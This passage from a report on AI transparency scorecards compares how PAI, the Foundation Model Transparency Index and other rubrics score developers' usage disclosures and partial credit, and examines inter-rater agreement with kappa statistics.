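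The sample also changed between the reports. BigCode and Inflection left, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek joined. BigCode had supplied some of the fullest evidence in 2025, and the three new companies had no 2025 rating to measure progress against.

Labeling the leaders separately from the rest fixes a weakness in the 2025 system, which gave each process a single level. A process would be rated low whether one developer published excellent reports and 11 published nothing, or all 12 each published a fragment. In the first case, outsiders can ask the other developers to copy the one good example, but in the second, no developer has yet published a complete example.

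But the split works only if the leaders are a sensible group. If the authors picked the companies that had done most on each practice, the leaders would look good almost by definition, and "significant" would describe a few of the best disclosures in the field. If the authors chose one group in advance and used it for all four practices, the label would be better evidence of how those companies behave. It's unclear from the page which they did.

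Each 2026 label also covers a whole practice. In 2025, ratings for the processes under incident reporting ranged from none to medium, and a single label would have hidden the difference between monitoring for misuse and reporting it.

PAI's written findings are more specific. Developers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. Some developers voluntarily report security incidents, but broader harms to users and society often go unnoticed. Developers have warned about risks to entry-level workers, but they haven't published research on the abuse of workers or how they source labour. They report environmental effects in different ways, which makes the figures hard to compare. They prioritise security risks over wider safety concerns when they collect feedback.

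Most of these are partial disclosures, and a sentence is enough to show which part is missing. A researcher who wants to know how often people use models for fraud learns from the finding on misuse that the figure isn't public. But the "moderate" rating leaders got for incident reporting could mean they publish a little about every kind of misuse, or a lot about one kind and nothing about the rest.

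## Usage totals without breakdowns, scored under each rule

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in December 2025, according to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). This is a usage total without a breakdown by purpose or location. Pratt and Tanjaya give this kind of total as an example of a disclosure that a yes-or-no decision handles badly. It is a good test case because both scorecards cover usage, and developers have published very different parts of their usage data.

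### What a total is good for

Developers count usage in users, messages or tokens, and these counts can grow at different rates. The number of users shows reach, but someone who asks one question a week counts as much as someone who chats all day. The number of messages shows how heavily people use a model. Tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes, come closest to measuring computing work. A programmer using a model on a large body of code can use far more tokens than a casual user, so token volume can double without any new users.

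A usage total is useful even without a breakdown. Some developers publish the environmental impact of an average exchange with a model, but Wan and colleagues point out that most don't say how much people use their models, so outsiders can't work out the cumulative impact. With a total, they could multiply the two figures. If an average query took 0.3 watt-hours of electricity and people sent a billion queries a day (both figures are invented), the model would use 300 megawatt-hours a day.

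Most other questions need a breakdown. Figures by use case show whether people want homework help, code or medical advice. Figures by sector show whether banks or hospitals rely on a model, which matters to regulators that oversee a single industry. Figures by country show a government how much a problem concerns its own citizens. The EU already makes online platforms and search engines report usage by country, and Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that similar rules may help with foundation models.

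If a developer publishes usage shares by country and by use case separately, readers still can't calculate how many people in Kenya ask for medical advice, because Kenyans may use the model differently from everyone else.

A breakdown without a total is also incomplete, because it doesn't show how many conversations each category contains. If 2% of a model's conversations concern medicine, that means 20,000 a day for a model with a million daily conversations and 20 million for one with a billion. A health ministry would probably react very differently to those two numbers.

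### What the rubrics ask for

PAI's process 1.4 is to "report aggregate usage statistics, across geographies, sectors, or use cases", and these should include high-risk use cases. A total alone doesn't satisfy this. Pratt and Tanjaya do include total chat time in their list of usage information that developers might share, so they consider a total worth publishing, but none of their five usage processes involves publishing one.

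The "or" is ambiguous. On the natural reading, one breakdown is enough, so a developer that published only usage by country would have adopted the process. But the mention of high-risk use cases could mean that country figures alone are not enough, since they don't cover risky uses. The report's limitations section describes a partial implementation as a total without figures for use case and geography, so a total with no breakdown is not enough, but it remains unclear whether adding one breakdown would be.

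The published rating also doesn't show whether one breakdown is enough to count as adoption. Process 1.4 was rated "low", which covers one to three adopters or any number of partial ones. The best evidence in the annex comes from Anthropic, which had published usage by use case and by language, but not by country. The rating is low whether Anthropic counts as an adopter or a partial adopter. The ambiguity would affect the rating if four developers each published a single breakdown, because the process would then be rated medium if one breakdown is enough and low if it isn't.

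The FMTI covers much of the same information with four yes-or-no indicators. The table gives the main requirements in the notes, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores from Stanford CRFM's published reports, the one on Anthropic and the *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

| 2025 FMTI indicator | What earns the point | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of usage | Queries per month, to one significant figure, for each of the top five distribution channels | 0 | 0 |
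| Classification of usage data | A dataset, aggregated or a sample, that shows categories of queries; access for researchers only is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Geographic statistics | Country-level figures that are "meaningful", even if incomplete or vague | 1 | 0 |
| Consumer/enterprise usage | The consumer and enterprise shares of queries or revenue, to two significant figures | 0 | 0 |

A distribution channel is a way to reach the model, such as the developer's own paid API or another company's cloud service. None of the four indicators requires a breakdown by sector, although the sample answer for classification comes close by sorting queries into "20 broad job-related categories".

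The thresholds vary a lot in strictness. A developer can get the geography point with vague figures for some countries, but one that says "most of our revenue comes from businesses" doesn't get the point for consumer and enterprise usage, because the notes require two significant figures. It isn't obvious why only one of these rough disclosures should count.

The amount indicator requires the number of queries broken down by channel, so an overall total doesn't meet it, even if the total is exact. A separate indicator covers users, but it requires monthly users for each of the developer's top five products. "More than 800 million weekly users" of ChatGPT meets neither indicator, because it counts users rather than queries and is a weekly figure for only one product. It does give a minimum for ChatGPT's monthly users, because everyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also uses it in that month.

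### What developers have published

Anthropic's main disclosure is the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. It relies on Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics without showing them to analysts. The first analyses drew on a million conversations. By September 2025, the series also listed the top 30 countries by share of global usage and the top 20 by usage per person.

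The FMTI's scorers gave Anthropic the classification point and noted that it had updated its Economic Index with data from August 2025. They also gave it the geography point, and their only justification was "Economic Index suffices". They gave 0 for the amount of usage because they found no information, and 0 for the split between consumers and enterprises, where the report's answer is "We cannot disclose this information". These scores describe the disclosure well because they show that Anthropic published shares but neither the total nor the consumer–enterprise split.

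The scorers were more generous on a related indicator, which covers whether a developer discloses the channels from which it has usage data. Anthropic got the point for listing the four places where people can use Claude 4, including cloud services run by Amazon and Google, though it didn't say whether those two companies pass usage data back to it.

A later report in the series, under Anthropic's *Economic Research*, adds data on use by firms as well as consumers and breaks Claude.ai usage down by country and region. That goes well beyond what the FMTI scored, but it wouldn't earn the consumer/enterprise point unless it gave the relative size of the two groups, since a developer can describe both in detail without revealing which is larger.

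OpenAI's comparable disclosure is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study of ChatGPT's consumer plans by OpenAI staff and outside economists. By July 2025, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study also found faster growth in lower-income countries. It therefore gives both a total and a breakdown by use case, which is more than the Economic Index offered at the time.

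OpenAI nevertheless scored 0 on all four indicators, each with the justification "No response", probably because of how the FMTI collected its evidence. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists OpenAI among the seven companies that submitted their own reports. Companies wrote their reports in May and June, before OpenAI's study came out in September, and OpenAI left the questions for these indicators blank. People and an AI agent searched for disclosures only from companies that submitted no report, such as Anthropic. The FMTI team prepared Anthropic's report, and the scorers accepted a document that also dated from September.

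If the scorers had applied their notes to the study, OpenAI would probably have earned the classification point. The geography point is less certain, because a comparison between richer and poorer groups of countries may not count as country-level. The amount point would have stayed at 0, since the figure of 18 billion messages a week covers only consumer ChatGPT, not the API. No scorer has made these judgements, but they suggest that much of the gap between Anthropic's two points and OpenAI's zero came from how the evidence was collected.

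OpenAI's December report on business use is more typical of what companies announce. OpenAI counts more than a million business customers. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* also lists seven million paid business seats and a 30% rise in the average number of messages per employee. Seven million is less than 1% of 800 million users, but business use may be a larger share than that, because employees may send far more messages than casual users and the seats don't include companies that build ChatGPT's underlying models into their own products. The growth rate doesn't help, because it has no starting number.

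Of the developers in PAI's evidence, Meta comes closest to publishing only totals. It announced that the token volume of its Llama models on its main cloud partners had more than doubled between May and July 2024. Pratt and Tanjaya list this as overall usage, but it isn't strictly a total because Meta didn't give the starting volume. In the 2025 FMTI, Meta earned none of the five points for usage data, including those for amount, classification and geography.

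The annex also lists download counts from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. It describes them as "total usage by token volume", which looks like a mistake. One download may lead to no use or to years of heavy use inside a company, so download counts are a poor substitute for counts of queries or tokens.

By 2026, the public had more information on AI usage than ever, according to Partnership on AI. It did not name the companies with the leading practices on usage disclosure, but Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates.

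### The same total under each rule

Real developers differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so this section uses two hypothetical ones. Each offers one model through an app and an API. The first announces that people sent two billion queries last month and publishes nothing else about usage. The second publishes a dataset with shares of usage by use case and by country, but no total.

| Rule | Total only | Shares only | Status of the result |
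|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no indicator for a total with breakdowns | 0 | 0 | Own application; neither scorecard has this indicator |
| The FMTI's four indicators | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Own application of the 2025 notes |
| PAI process 1.4 | Partial | Adopted, if one breakdown is enough | Total only: Pratt and Tanjaya's example. Shares only: own application |
| A four-level scale for each developer, with one step each for the total, use cases and countries | Low | Medium | Own application; PAI's levels rate the whole field |

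A single yes-or-no indicator gives both developers 0, and the FMTI's usual remedy is to split it.

In this case, though, splitting doesn't help the developer that disclosed only a total. It gets 0 on the amount indicator because it didn't break down its two billion queries between the app and the programmers' interface. If it had only the app, the same announcement would earn the point. A lenient scorer might award it anyway, but the notes don't provide for that. Splitting the indicator again, into one for total monthly queries and one for the breakdown by channel, would fix this.

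The four-level scale works better here because a score of "low" shows that the developer published something. But a developer that published only country shares would also get "low". As with compute, separate indicators seem better, provided that one of them can be met with a plain total.

Under PAI's rule, bare totals from all 12 developers in the 2025 sample would still have left process 1.4 at low.

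### Why developers hold breakdowns back

Companies like to announce totals, because a large number of users is good advertising. They have more reasons to keep breakdowns to themselves.

Privacy is one reason a developer might withhold usage breakdowns. Chat logs contain personal data, which a developer often can't legally share without consent, and its contracts with business customers may stop it from revealing what they do with the model. Even a table of totals can expose people if a cell counts very few of them. If only three users in a country ask about a rare disease, publishing a figure for that disease in that country comes close to identifying them.

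Anthropic's Clio shows that a developer can publish useful breakdowns while protecting users' privacy. A model first summarizes each conversation briefly, leaving out personal details. The software then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, and discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. Analysts see only the remaining groups. Anthropic compares the result to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. OpenAI's study also used automated classification to keep researchers from reading users' messages.

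Pratt and Tanjaya mention other techniques, including differential privacy, which adds a small amount of random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out from them whether a particular person is in the data. The noise hardly affects a share based on millions of conversations, but it can badly distort a count of 20.

Such methods answer the privacy objection for broad categories and large countries. PAI goes further in its 2026 findings, stating that developers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models "without compromising privacy". That is probably too strong for rare uses, including some of those that most worry policymakers, because Clio protects people by dropping small groups. A developer may therefore need a separate, targeted count for the high-risk use cases in process 1.4. Outsiders also can't check how well the software sorted the conversations,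 because they can't read them.

Privacy tools don't address developers' concerns about competition. A breakdown by industry shows rivals where a developer's customers are, and a better breakdown is more useful to them. Pratt and Tanjaya acknowledge that developers may want to keep usage data from competitors, and that publishing it can attract legal scrutiny. For example, a company that reported that many people used its chatbot for medical advice might be asked what it had done to make that advice safe.

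Rough or restricted figures can reduce this downside. Under the FMTI, developers need to report queries to only one significant figure, so a developer with 54 million queries on a channel can report 50 million. A developer can also meet the index's classification indicator with a dataset that researchers can use only under a licence. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest giving aggregated data to a trusted third party, which would help a regulator more than the public. These options weaken the case for publishing nothing, though a company may still reasonably object to naming its five largest customers, as another FMTI indicator requires.

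People can run open models on their own computers, and Pratt and Tanjaya write that monitoring usage logs isn't currently technically feasible for these models' developers. The companies that host the models or build apps with them may have the data, but they have to protect their customers' privacy and often have no contract that allows them to pass it on.

This limit applies to only part of an open model's use. Meta got token figures from its cloud partners, so it could presumably have asked them for a rough split by country. Intermediaries that route requests to many companies' models can also see how people use the open ones. Some developers of closed models also can't see all of their models' use. Wan and colleagues report that IBM, whose model is open, and Writer, whose model is closed, lack information on usage from the businesses that deploy their models.

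### "Cannot know" and "will not say"

PAI's levels don't distinguish between a developer that can't see how people use its model and one that has the figures but keeps them secret. In 2024, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Stability AI told the FMTI that they didn't share usage data externally. Under process 1.4, such a refusal counts the same as having no data to share.

On some indicators, the 2025 FMTI distinguishes between developers that withhold data and those that don't have it. Under the scoring notes for a developer's top outside products and its largest business customers, a company gets the point if it says it doesn't have access to the data. On outside products, Anthropic pointed to more than 50 customer case studies but wrote that it was "not able to share" the usage of products built on Claude, and it got 0. It would have earned the point if it could have truthfully said it didn't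 have the figures, although outsiders would have learned no more about the products.

A developer that refuses to disclose something therefore gets 0, as if it had said nothing, while one that says it cannot know gets the same point as one that answers fully. Writer earned all five points for usage data, IBM earned four, and Anthropic, which has the best-known public dataset, came third with three. Yet Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as a leader in usage transparency. They also write that no company gives detailed statistics on the amount of usage, even though Writer got the point for it. Writer, and perhaps IBM, most likely earned some of these points by explaining what they didn't know.

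A rubric would be better if it recorded "cannot know" separately from 0 and 1, because the remedy depends on why the data is missing. If a developer lacks the data, a policymaker can turn to the cloud companies or encourage contracts that let those companies share it, whereas a disclosure rule is an option when the developer has the data and refuses to publish it. A separate mark would also be fairer to developers of open models, who shouldn't look secretive for failing to report usage on other people's computers.

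The main danger is that a developer could say it cannot know its usage figures when it has chosen not to collect them or ask its partners for them. The FMTI's rule on data workers has an odd result, since a developer can earn that point by disclosing that it isn't aware of the workers' pay and conditions. Scorers could guard against this by asking the developer to explain why it lacks the data and who has it, as the FMTI already does for energy use. They could also check the answer against the list of channels from which the developer receives usage data, but they would have to enforce that indicator more strictly than they did for Anthropic.

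Many developers would need more than one mark because they know only part of the answer. The developer of an open model might have exact figures for its own app, be able to get rough ones from cloud partners, and have none for downloads. The FMTI's amount indicator already covers each channel separately, so each could have either a number or one of the two marks. OpenAI's four zeros would get neither mark, since a blank answer doesn't show whether the company lacked the figures, refused to give them or skipped the question.

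## How other scorecards give partial credit

Unlike the FMTI and PAI's 2025 report, several other scorecards give individual companies partial credit. Five of them show most of the ways to do this.

The oldest of these scorecards comes from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR), which rates internet and telecom companies on privacy and free expression. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, June 2023) rated 10 developers against a draft of the European Union's AI law. The European Open Source AI Index, which Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse founded at Radboud University in the Netherlands, rates supposedly open models on how open they are.

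The two newest schemes are from 2025. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades what developers report about bias, emissions, labour and other social effects. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to grade developers' published documentation.

In the table, a "ladder" is the set of descriptions, one per level, that raters compare with the evidence.

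| Scorecard | Levels | Ladder | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking Digital Rights | Full (100), partial (50), none (0), under the 2020 rules | Same for every item | Active, with a new edition in June 2026 |
| Bommasani and colleagues' EU rubric | 0 to 4 | A different one for each of 12 requirements | Finished; describes June 2023 only |
| European Open Source AI Index | Open (1), partial (0.5), closed (0), as of 2024 | Same for every feature | Active; current version from August 2026 |
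| Reuel and colleagues | 0 to 3 | One for five topics, an adjusted one for two | Covers models up to the third quarter of 2025 |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Detailed, mentioned, absent | Same for every item | Scored 50 models in 2025 |

### A single middle level

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) splits each of its 58 indicators into elements, which are narrower questions. Under its *2020 Research Process*, a company earns 100 points for an element it fully meets, 50 for one it partly meets and 0 for one it doesn't meet. A company partly meets an element if it discloses only some of the things the element asks for, or if its disclosure isn't comprehensive enough for the element's full scope.

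Suppose a hypothetical element covers how many demands for user data a company received from each country's government. A company that publishes only a worldwide total would get 50, and so would one that publishes figures for 60 countries and leaves out two. Scoring is fairly easy because any partial disclosure gets 50, but the score doesn't distinguish a small part of the answer from a nearly complete one.

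RDR is better at recording why a company got no credit. Raters choose "no disclosure found" when they can't find anything relevant, and "no" when the company has published something that specifically leaves out what the element requires. Both are worth 0, but a reader can tell them apart. Raters can also mark an element "N/A", which removes it from the company's average.

RDR denies a company credit even when national law forbids the disclosure, but the written analysis explains the circumstances. The 2025 FMTI is more lenient when a contract forbids the disclosure.

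No company scored above 50% in Ranking Digital Rights' 2025 edition on large technology companies (*Executive Summary*, 2025). Under the 2020 point values, a company could reach 50% by fully meeting half of the elements or by partly meeting all of them. Ranking Digital Rights (2026) published a new edition on 12 telecom companies in June.

The European Open Source AI Index also has one middle level, and its founders have a good argument for it. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) call openness "gradient", because some models are more open than others, and "composite", because it has many parts. Meta markets its Llama models as open source, but Dingemanse and Liesenfeld find that very little about them is open except the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so calling Llama simply open or closed would mislead people.

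Whether a model counts as open also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act treats open systems differently from closed ones but doesn't define openness, so a company could put an open licence on one component and claim an exemption for the whole model.

In their 2024 paper on the index, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse gave each feature of a model 1 point if it was open, half a point if partial and none if closed, then ranked models by their totals. The index's 27 August 2026 version has 15 features in three groups: availability, documentation and access. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is fourth in a list that appears to run from most to least open, and Llama 3.3 is twelfth from the end.

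Because of the half-point, adding up the features can hide differences that the separate scores show. A model with partly open weights and partly open training data earns 1 point for the two features, as does a model with fully open weights and closed training data. Someone who wants to run the model would much prefer the second, while someone who wants to study what went into it would prefer the first.

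### Levels that count items

Bommasani and colleagues' EU rubric has three levels of partial credit instead of one. The team found 22 requirements for foundation model developers in the European Parliament's draft and scored the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. Each was worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48. The draft stated obligations only in general terms, so the team wrote its own scoring scale for each requirement and set these out in *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*.

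Six of the 12 ladders are additive, which means that raters check for listed items and add up the points. For energy, a developer earns one point for each of these:

- its energy use
- its emissions
- how it measured them
- what it did to reduce them

Each level is anchored to a number of named items. A 2 for energy means that the developer disclosed two of the four items, so the rater never has to judge the disclosure's overall quality. The score doesn't show which two, but the team published a written justification for every score.

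An anchored ladder also shows what would earn the next point. For risks, the four items are a list of risks, a list of measures to reduce them, an account of how well those measures work, and an explanation of why the remaining risks cannot be mitigated. None of the 10 developers gave that explanation, so none should have scored more than 3.

Although an additive ladder gives partial credit for a requirement as a whole, each one-point item is still yes-or-no. On the compute ladder, for example, one item is the training time together with the number and type of chips. Read literally, the ladder gives no point to a developer that publishes the chip details but not the time, even though that developer has disclosed most of the item.

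Hugging Face's BLOOM earned the highest total, 36 out of 48 (Tech Brew, 2023). EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources. Google's PaLM 2, a closed model, earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment.

Four months later, the rubric's four authors and four others launched the FMTI, which used yes-or-no scoring. The change was smaller than it looks, because the additive ladders already consisted mostly of yes-or-no decisions. Energy use and emissions, for example, had been two items on one ladder and became two FMTI indicators. The same happened to tests for unintentional harms, such as bias, and intentional harms, such as malicious use. The main change was dropping the other kind of ladder, on which raters judge how good a disclosure is.

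The EU rubric is now out of date. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reports that EU lawmakers reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023. According to a note on the 2023 assessment, both the law and companies' practices have changed considerably since then.

### Levels that depend on judgement

The same rubric file also contains ladders with no list of items. The one for copyrighted training data goes like this:

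| Points | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| 0 | No description |
| 1 | A very generic or vague acknowledgement |
| 2 to 3 | Some "grounded" discussion of specific copyrighted materials |
| 4 | A fine-grained separation of copyrighted from other data |

The rater has to decide what counts as vague or grounded. Scores of 2 and 3 share one description, so there is no written rule for choosing between them. The scoring scales for data governance and capabilities have the same gap.

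On five of the 12 requirements, a developer gets 1 point even for a generic statement, such as saying that it trained on "Internet data". Generic statements on all five would earn 5 of the 48 points. Five points is a lot at the bottom of the table, where AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 12.

Judgement-based levels can measure the depth of a disclosure better than separate yes-or-no indicators can. Reuel and colleagues, for example, used such levels to score 186 reports that developers published when they released models, rating each report on seven topics. Their scale illustrates its two middle levels with sample sentences.

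| Score | What the developer reports | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, or only a generic reference | None |
| 1 | A vague mention of an evaluation | "We check for X" |
| 2 | Concrete results or methods, without enough detail | "Our model scores X% on the Y benchmark" |
| 3 | Enough about the method to understand or repeat the evaluation | None |

The sample sentences make the levels easier to apply than the labels "vague" and "grounded" would alone. A rater who finds a benchmark score with no explanation of the test can match it to the sample sentence for level 2.

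Meta's reports on bias show what the middle levels add. Meta scored 3 for Llama 1 and Llama 2, released in 2023, and 1 for Llama 4 in 2025. Yes-or-no scoring would have missed this decline if any mention of bias earned a yes. Requiring results would have captured the decline, but Llama 4 would have received a 0, the same score as if Meta hadn't mentioned bias.

The boundary between a generic reference, which scores 0, and a vague mention, which scores 1, is less convincing. One of the study's sample sentences for a 1 is "Our model can exhibit X". That describes no evaluation, and another rater could easily call it generic. First-party reports averaged only 0.72, so many decisions must have been near this boundary. The researchers spot-checked one another's scores but didn't calculate how often raters agreed.

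They also assessed only whether a developer reported an evaluation, not whether the evaluation was sound. A thorough description of a poorly designed bias test could therefore earn a 3.

Mamirov and colleagues automated the scoring. Their system searches the web for a model's documentation on each item, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Three language models then independently label what it found as detailed, mentioned (present but superficial or vague) or absent, and the system uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total, so anyone could repeat the scoring every time a developer updated its documents.

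The middle label is useful on its own. Mamirov and colleagues also applied the three labels to 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found that about 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation, but that these sections rarely went into depth. Counting only whether a card had a safety section would have made the documentation look better than it was.

The paper does not fully specify its scoring rule, however. Three judges choosing among three labels can each pick a different one, and the paper has no rule for such a tie. The text refers to 23 items, but the table of weights lists 36. More importantly, the paper never gives the number of points that "mentioned" earns. The weights add up to 100, so a developer that mentioned every item superficially would score 50 if the label earned half credit and 25 if it earned a quarter.

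The published results hint that "mentioned" may earn no points. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each item is worth 4 points per model, and all three losses are multiples of four. If "mentioned" earned nothing, the losses would always be multiples of four, and the three labels would amount to yes-or-no scoring in the point totals. But half credit could also produce these numbers by chance, and the authors write that superficial statements receive "lower scores" than comprehensive ones, which sounds more like partial credit.

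The Atlas also reports that xAI reached about 80% compliance, while the FMTI gave the company 14 out of 100 in December 2025. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what the two scorecards cover. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to critical risks and safety evaluation, which are the main subjects of xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1. It has no items on data workers or how many people use a model. But without a value for "mentioned", nobody can work out how much of the 80% is credit for superficial statements.

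### One ladder for everything, or one for each indicator

RDR, the openness index and the Atlas each apply the same three levels to every item. Raters have only one scale to learn, and the makers can add an item without writing new levels for it. But "partial" has to fit very different things. A developer can release part of a dataset, but it is much less clear what it would mean to disclose part of a release date, one of the Atlas's items.

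Reuel and colleagues adjusted their general scoring scale for two of their seven topics, environmental and financial costs, because developers don't usually report these as benchmark results. A developer can get a 1 for technical details that let outsiders estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and how long it ran. A concrete figure for a substantial part of the work gets a 2, and a figure with its context and method gets a 3. They didn't count the prices developers charge customers, because prices reflect product strategy rather than what a system costs to build and run.

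This adjusted scale gives credit for a kind of partial disclosure that earned no points in the 2023 FMTI. On a similar scale, developers would have scored 1 if outsiders could estimate their compute usage and 0 if they disclosed nothing about it.

The adjusted score of 1 now covers two kinds of evidence. A developer can get it by disclosing chip types and running times, which researchers can use in calculations. Because the team also kept the original meaning, a developer can get the same score for a vague statement that it monitors its emissions, which researchers can't use. It would have been better to put these on separate levels.

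The EU rubric tailored partial credit the most. It has a separate scale for each requirement, so the team could fit the number of levels to the subject. The requirement to say in which EU countries a model is available, for example, can be scored only 0, 2 or 4, apparently because the team saw no useful levels in between. A developer gets 2 for naming the countries where it does or doesn't permit use, and 4 for describing its practice in each one.

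Because each item has its own scale, the same score means different things. A developer gets a 2 on energy for disclosing any two of four facts, a 2 on EU countries for a list of countries, and a 2 on copyright for a "grounded" discussion. Scoring 2 on both energy and copyright doesn't necessarily mean that a developer is equally open about them.

Using a separate scale for each type of disclosure doesn't remove the need for judgement either. The *Openness Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has its own scale for training data. "No or limited disclosure" earns 0, "partial data source detail and categorization" earns 1, and the full data mix earns 2. A rater still has to decide whether a disclosure is "limited" or "partial".

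## Whether raters agree, and what extra levels cost

The FMTI's double scoring is a partial test of whether yes-or-no decisions leave less room for personal judgement. The table shows how often the two scorers agreed before discussing their differences.

| Edition | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
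| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 (estimate) |

These rates are high, but two scorers would often agree even if neither read the evidence. If each gave a 0 nine times out of ten at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for 2023. With an observed agreement of 85.2%, this implies a chance agreement of about 55%, so the scorers' agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

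The later papers give only the agreement rate. The estimates in the table assume that both scorers awarded points at about the average rate, which was 31% in 2025 before companies replied.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows why correcting for chance matters. Experts judged whether comments in reviews of scientific papers were correct, and they agreed 85.8% of the time, slightly more often than the FMTI's scorers did in 2023. But they gave most comments the same verdict, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and kappa was only 0.28. When they rated the comments' significance on three levels, they agreed just 59.9% of the time, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.31.

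The FMTI's figures probably overstate how well outsiders would agree, because both scorers belonged to the team behind the index. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests using scorers from outside the team in future.

The averages also mix easy cases with hard ones. In 2025, Midjourney and Mistral scored 0 on all 34 indicators for the resources behind their models, and scorers can easily agree when a developer has published nothing. If, to take an invented figure, 80% of the 1,300 cases were clear and the scorers agreed on all of them, they would have disagreed on about half of the rest, as often as if each had tossed a coin. Many of the disagreements were probably about partial disclosures, but the papers give no separate agreement rate for them.

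### Near misses on a graded scale

On a four-level scale, a rater who chooses "low" and one who chooses "medium" disagree less than raters who choose "none" and "high". Ordinary kappa counts both disagreements equally, while weighted kappa counts the smaller one as partial agreement.

The simplest version uses linear weights, which *Test–retest reliability of an infectious disease questionnaire* defines like this:

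weight = 1 − (levels apart) / (number of levels − 1)

With four levels, identical ratings count as 1, ratings one level apart count as 2/3, ratings two levels apart count as 1/3, and "none" against "high" counts as 0. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary kappa. Quadratic weights square the amount subtracted from 1, so ratings one level apart count as 8/9.

For example, suppose two raters each rate the same 100 disclosures and use each of the four levels 25 times. They agree on 70. The table compares two cases for the other 30. In the first, the raters differ by one level each time, and these disagreements are spread evenly over the three boundaries between levels. In the second, one rater chooses "none" and the other "high" in each disagreement.

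| | 30 near misses | 30 opposite ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with linear weights | 90% | 70% |
| Chance agreement with linear weights | 58% | 58% |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.88 | −0.08 |

In practice, the choice of weights can make the same ratings look mediocre or fairly good. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and came within one level on 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* recommends publishing an agreement figure that isn't corrected for chance beside the corrected one, and reporting how often raters used each level.

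The example with 30 near misses also shows how extra levels can lower agreement. Suppose the same raters scored those 100 disclosures yes or no, with "medium" as the threshold. Only the 10 disagreements between "low" and "medium" would remain, so agreement would rise from 70% to 90%. The raters would be no better at judging disclosures, but they would have one boundary to disagree about instead of three.

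When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no item, their scores differ by a full point. When they are one level apart on a scale of four evenly spaced levels, their scores differ by a third of a point, so 30 of these smaller disagreements add up to the same 10 points as 10 yes-or-no disagreements. Extra levels make exact agreement rarer, but they make scores less reliable only if raters find the added boundaries harder to judge.

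### Whether the middle levels are harder to judge

Few graded ratings of AI developers include figures on how well raters agreed, and PAI's reports don't appear to include any. The best exception is the study by Reuel and colleagues. They originally relied on spot checks, but the version that appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, includes a test in which pairs of raters independently scored 390 items from 0 to 3. The raters gave the same score 85.4% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.2% of the time. Only two items got a 0 from one rater and a 3 from the other.

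These raters gave identical scores about as often with four levels as the FMTI's scorers did with two in 2023. If the levels are evenly spaced, these raters' scores differed by an average of 6% of the full scale, compared with 15% for the FMTI in 2023 and 11% in 2025.

This comparison probably makes the graded scale look better than it should. Of the 390 items, 250 came from reports published after a model's release, mostly by outsiders, and those usually scored near the top. The other 140 came from developers' own release reports, and about two-thirds of all the study's scores for such reports were 0. Raters therefore used the middle levels less than they might on another scorecard.

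Reuel and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to weighted kappa but still works when different people rate different items. It was 0.75 for developers' own reports and 0.83 for the later ones. They counted near misses as partial agreement, so the 0.75 isn't directly comparable with the FMTI's 0.67. Still, using four levels didn't make these ratings unreliable.

In *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of test questions leaking into training data, two coders rated disclosure in 12 system cards, 19 benchmark papers and seven third-party reports as absent, partial or full. Their weighted kappa was 0.46. Merging "partial" with "full" raised it to 0.56, but merging "absent" with "partial" raised it only to 0.49. The coders agreed more closely on whether a document mentioned something at all than on whether it gave enough detail.

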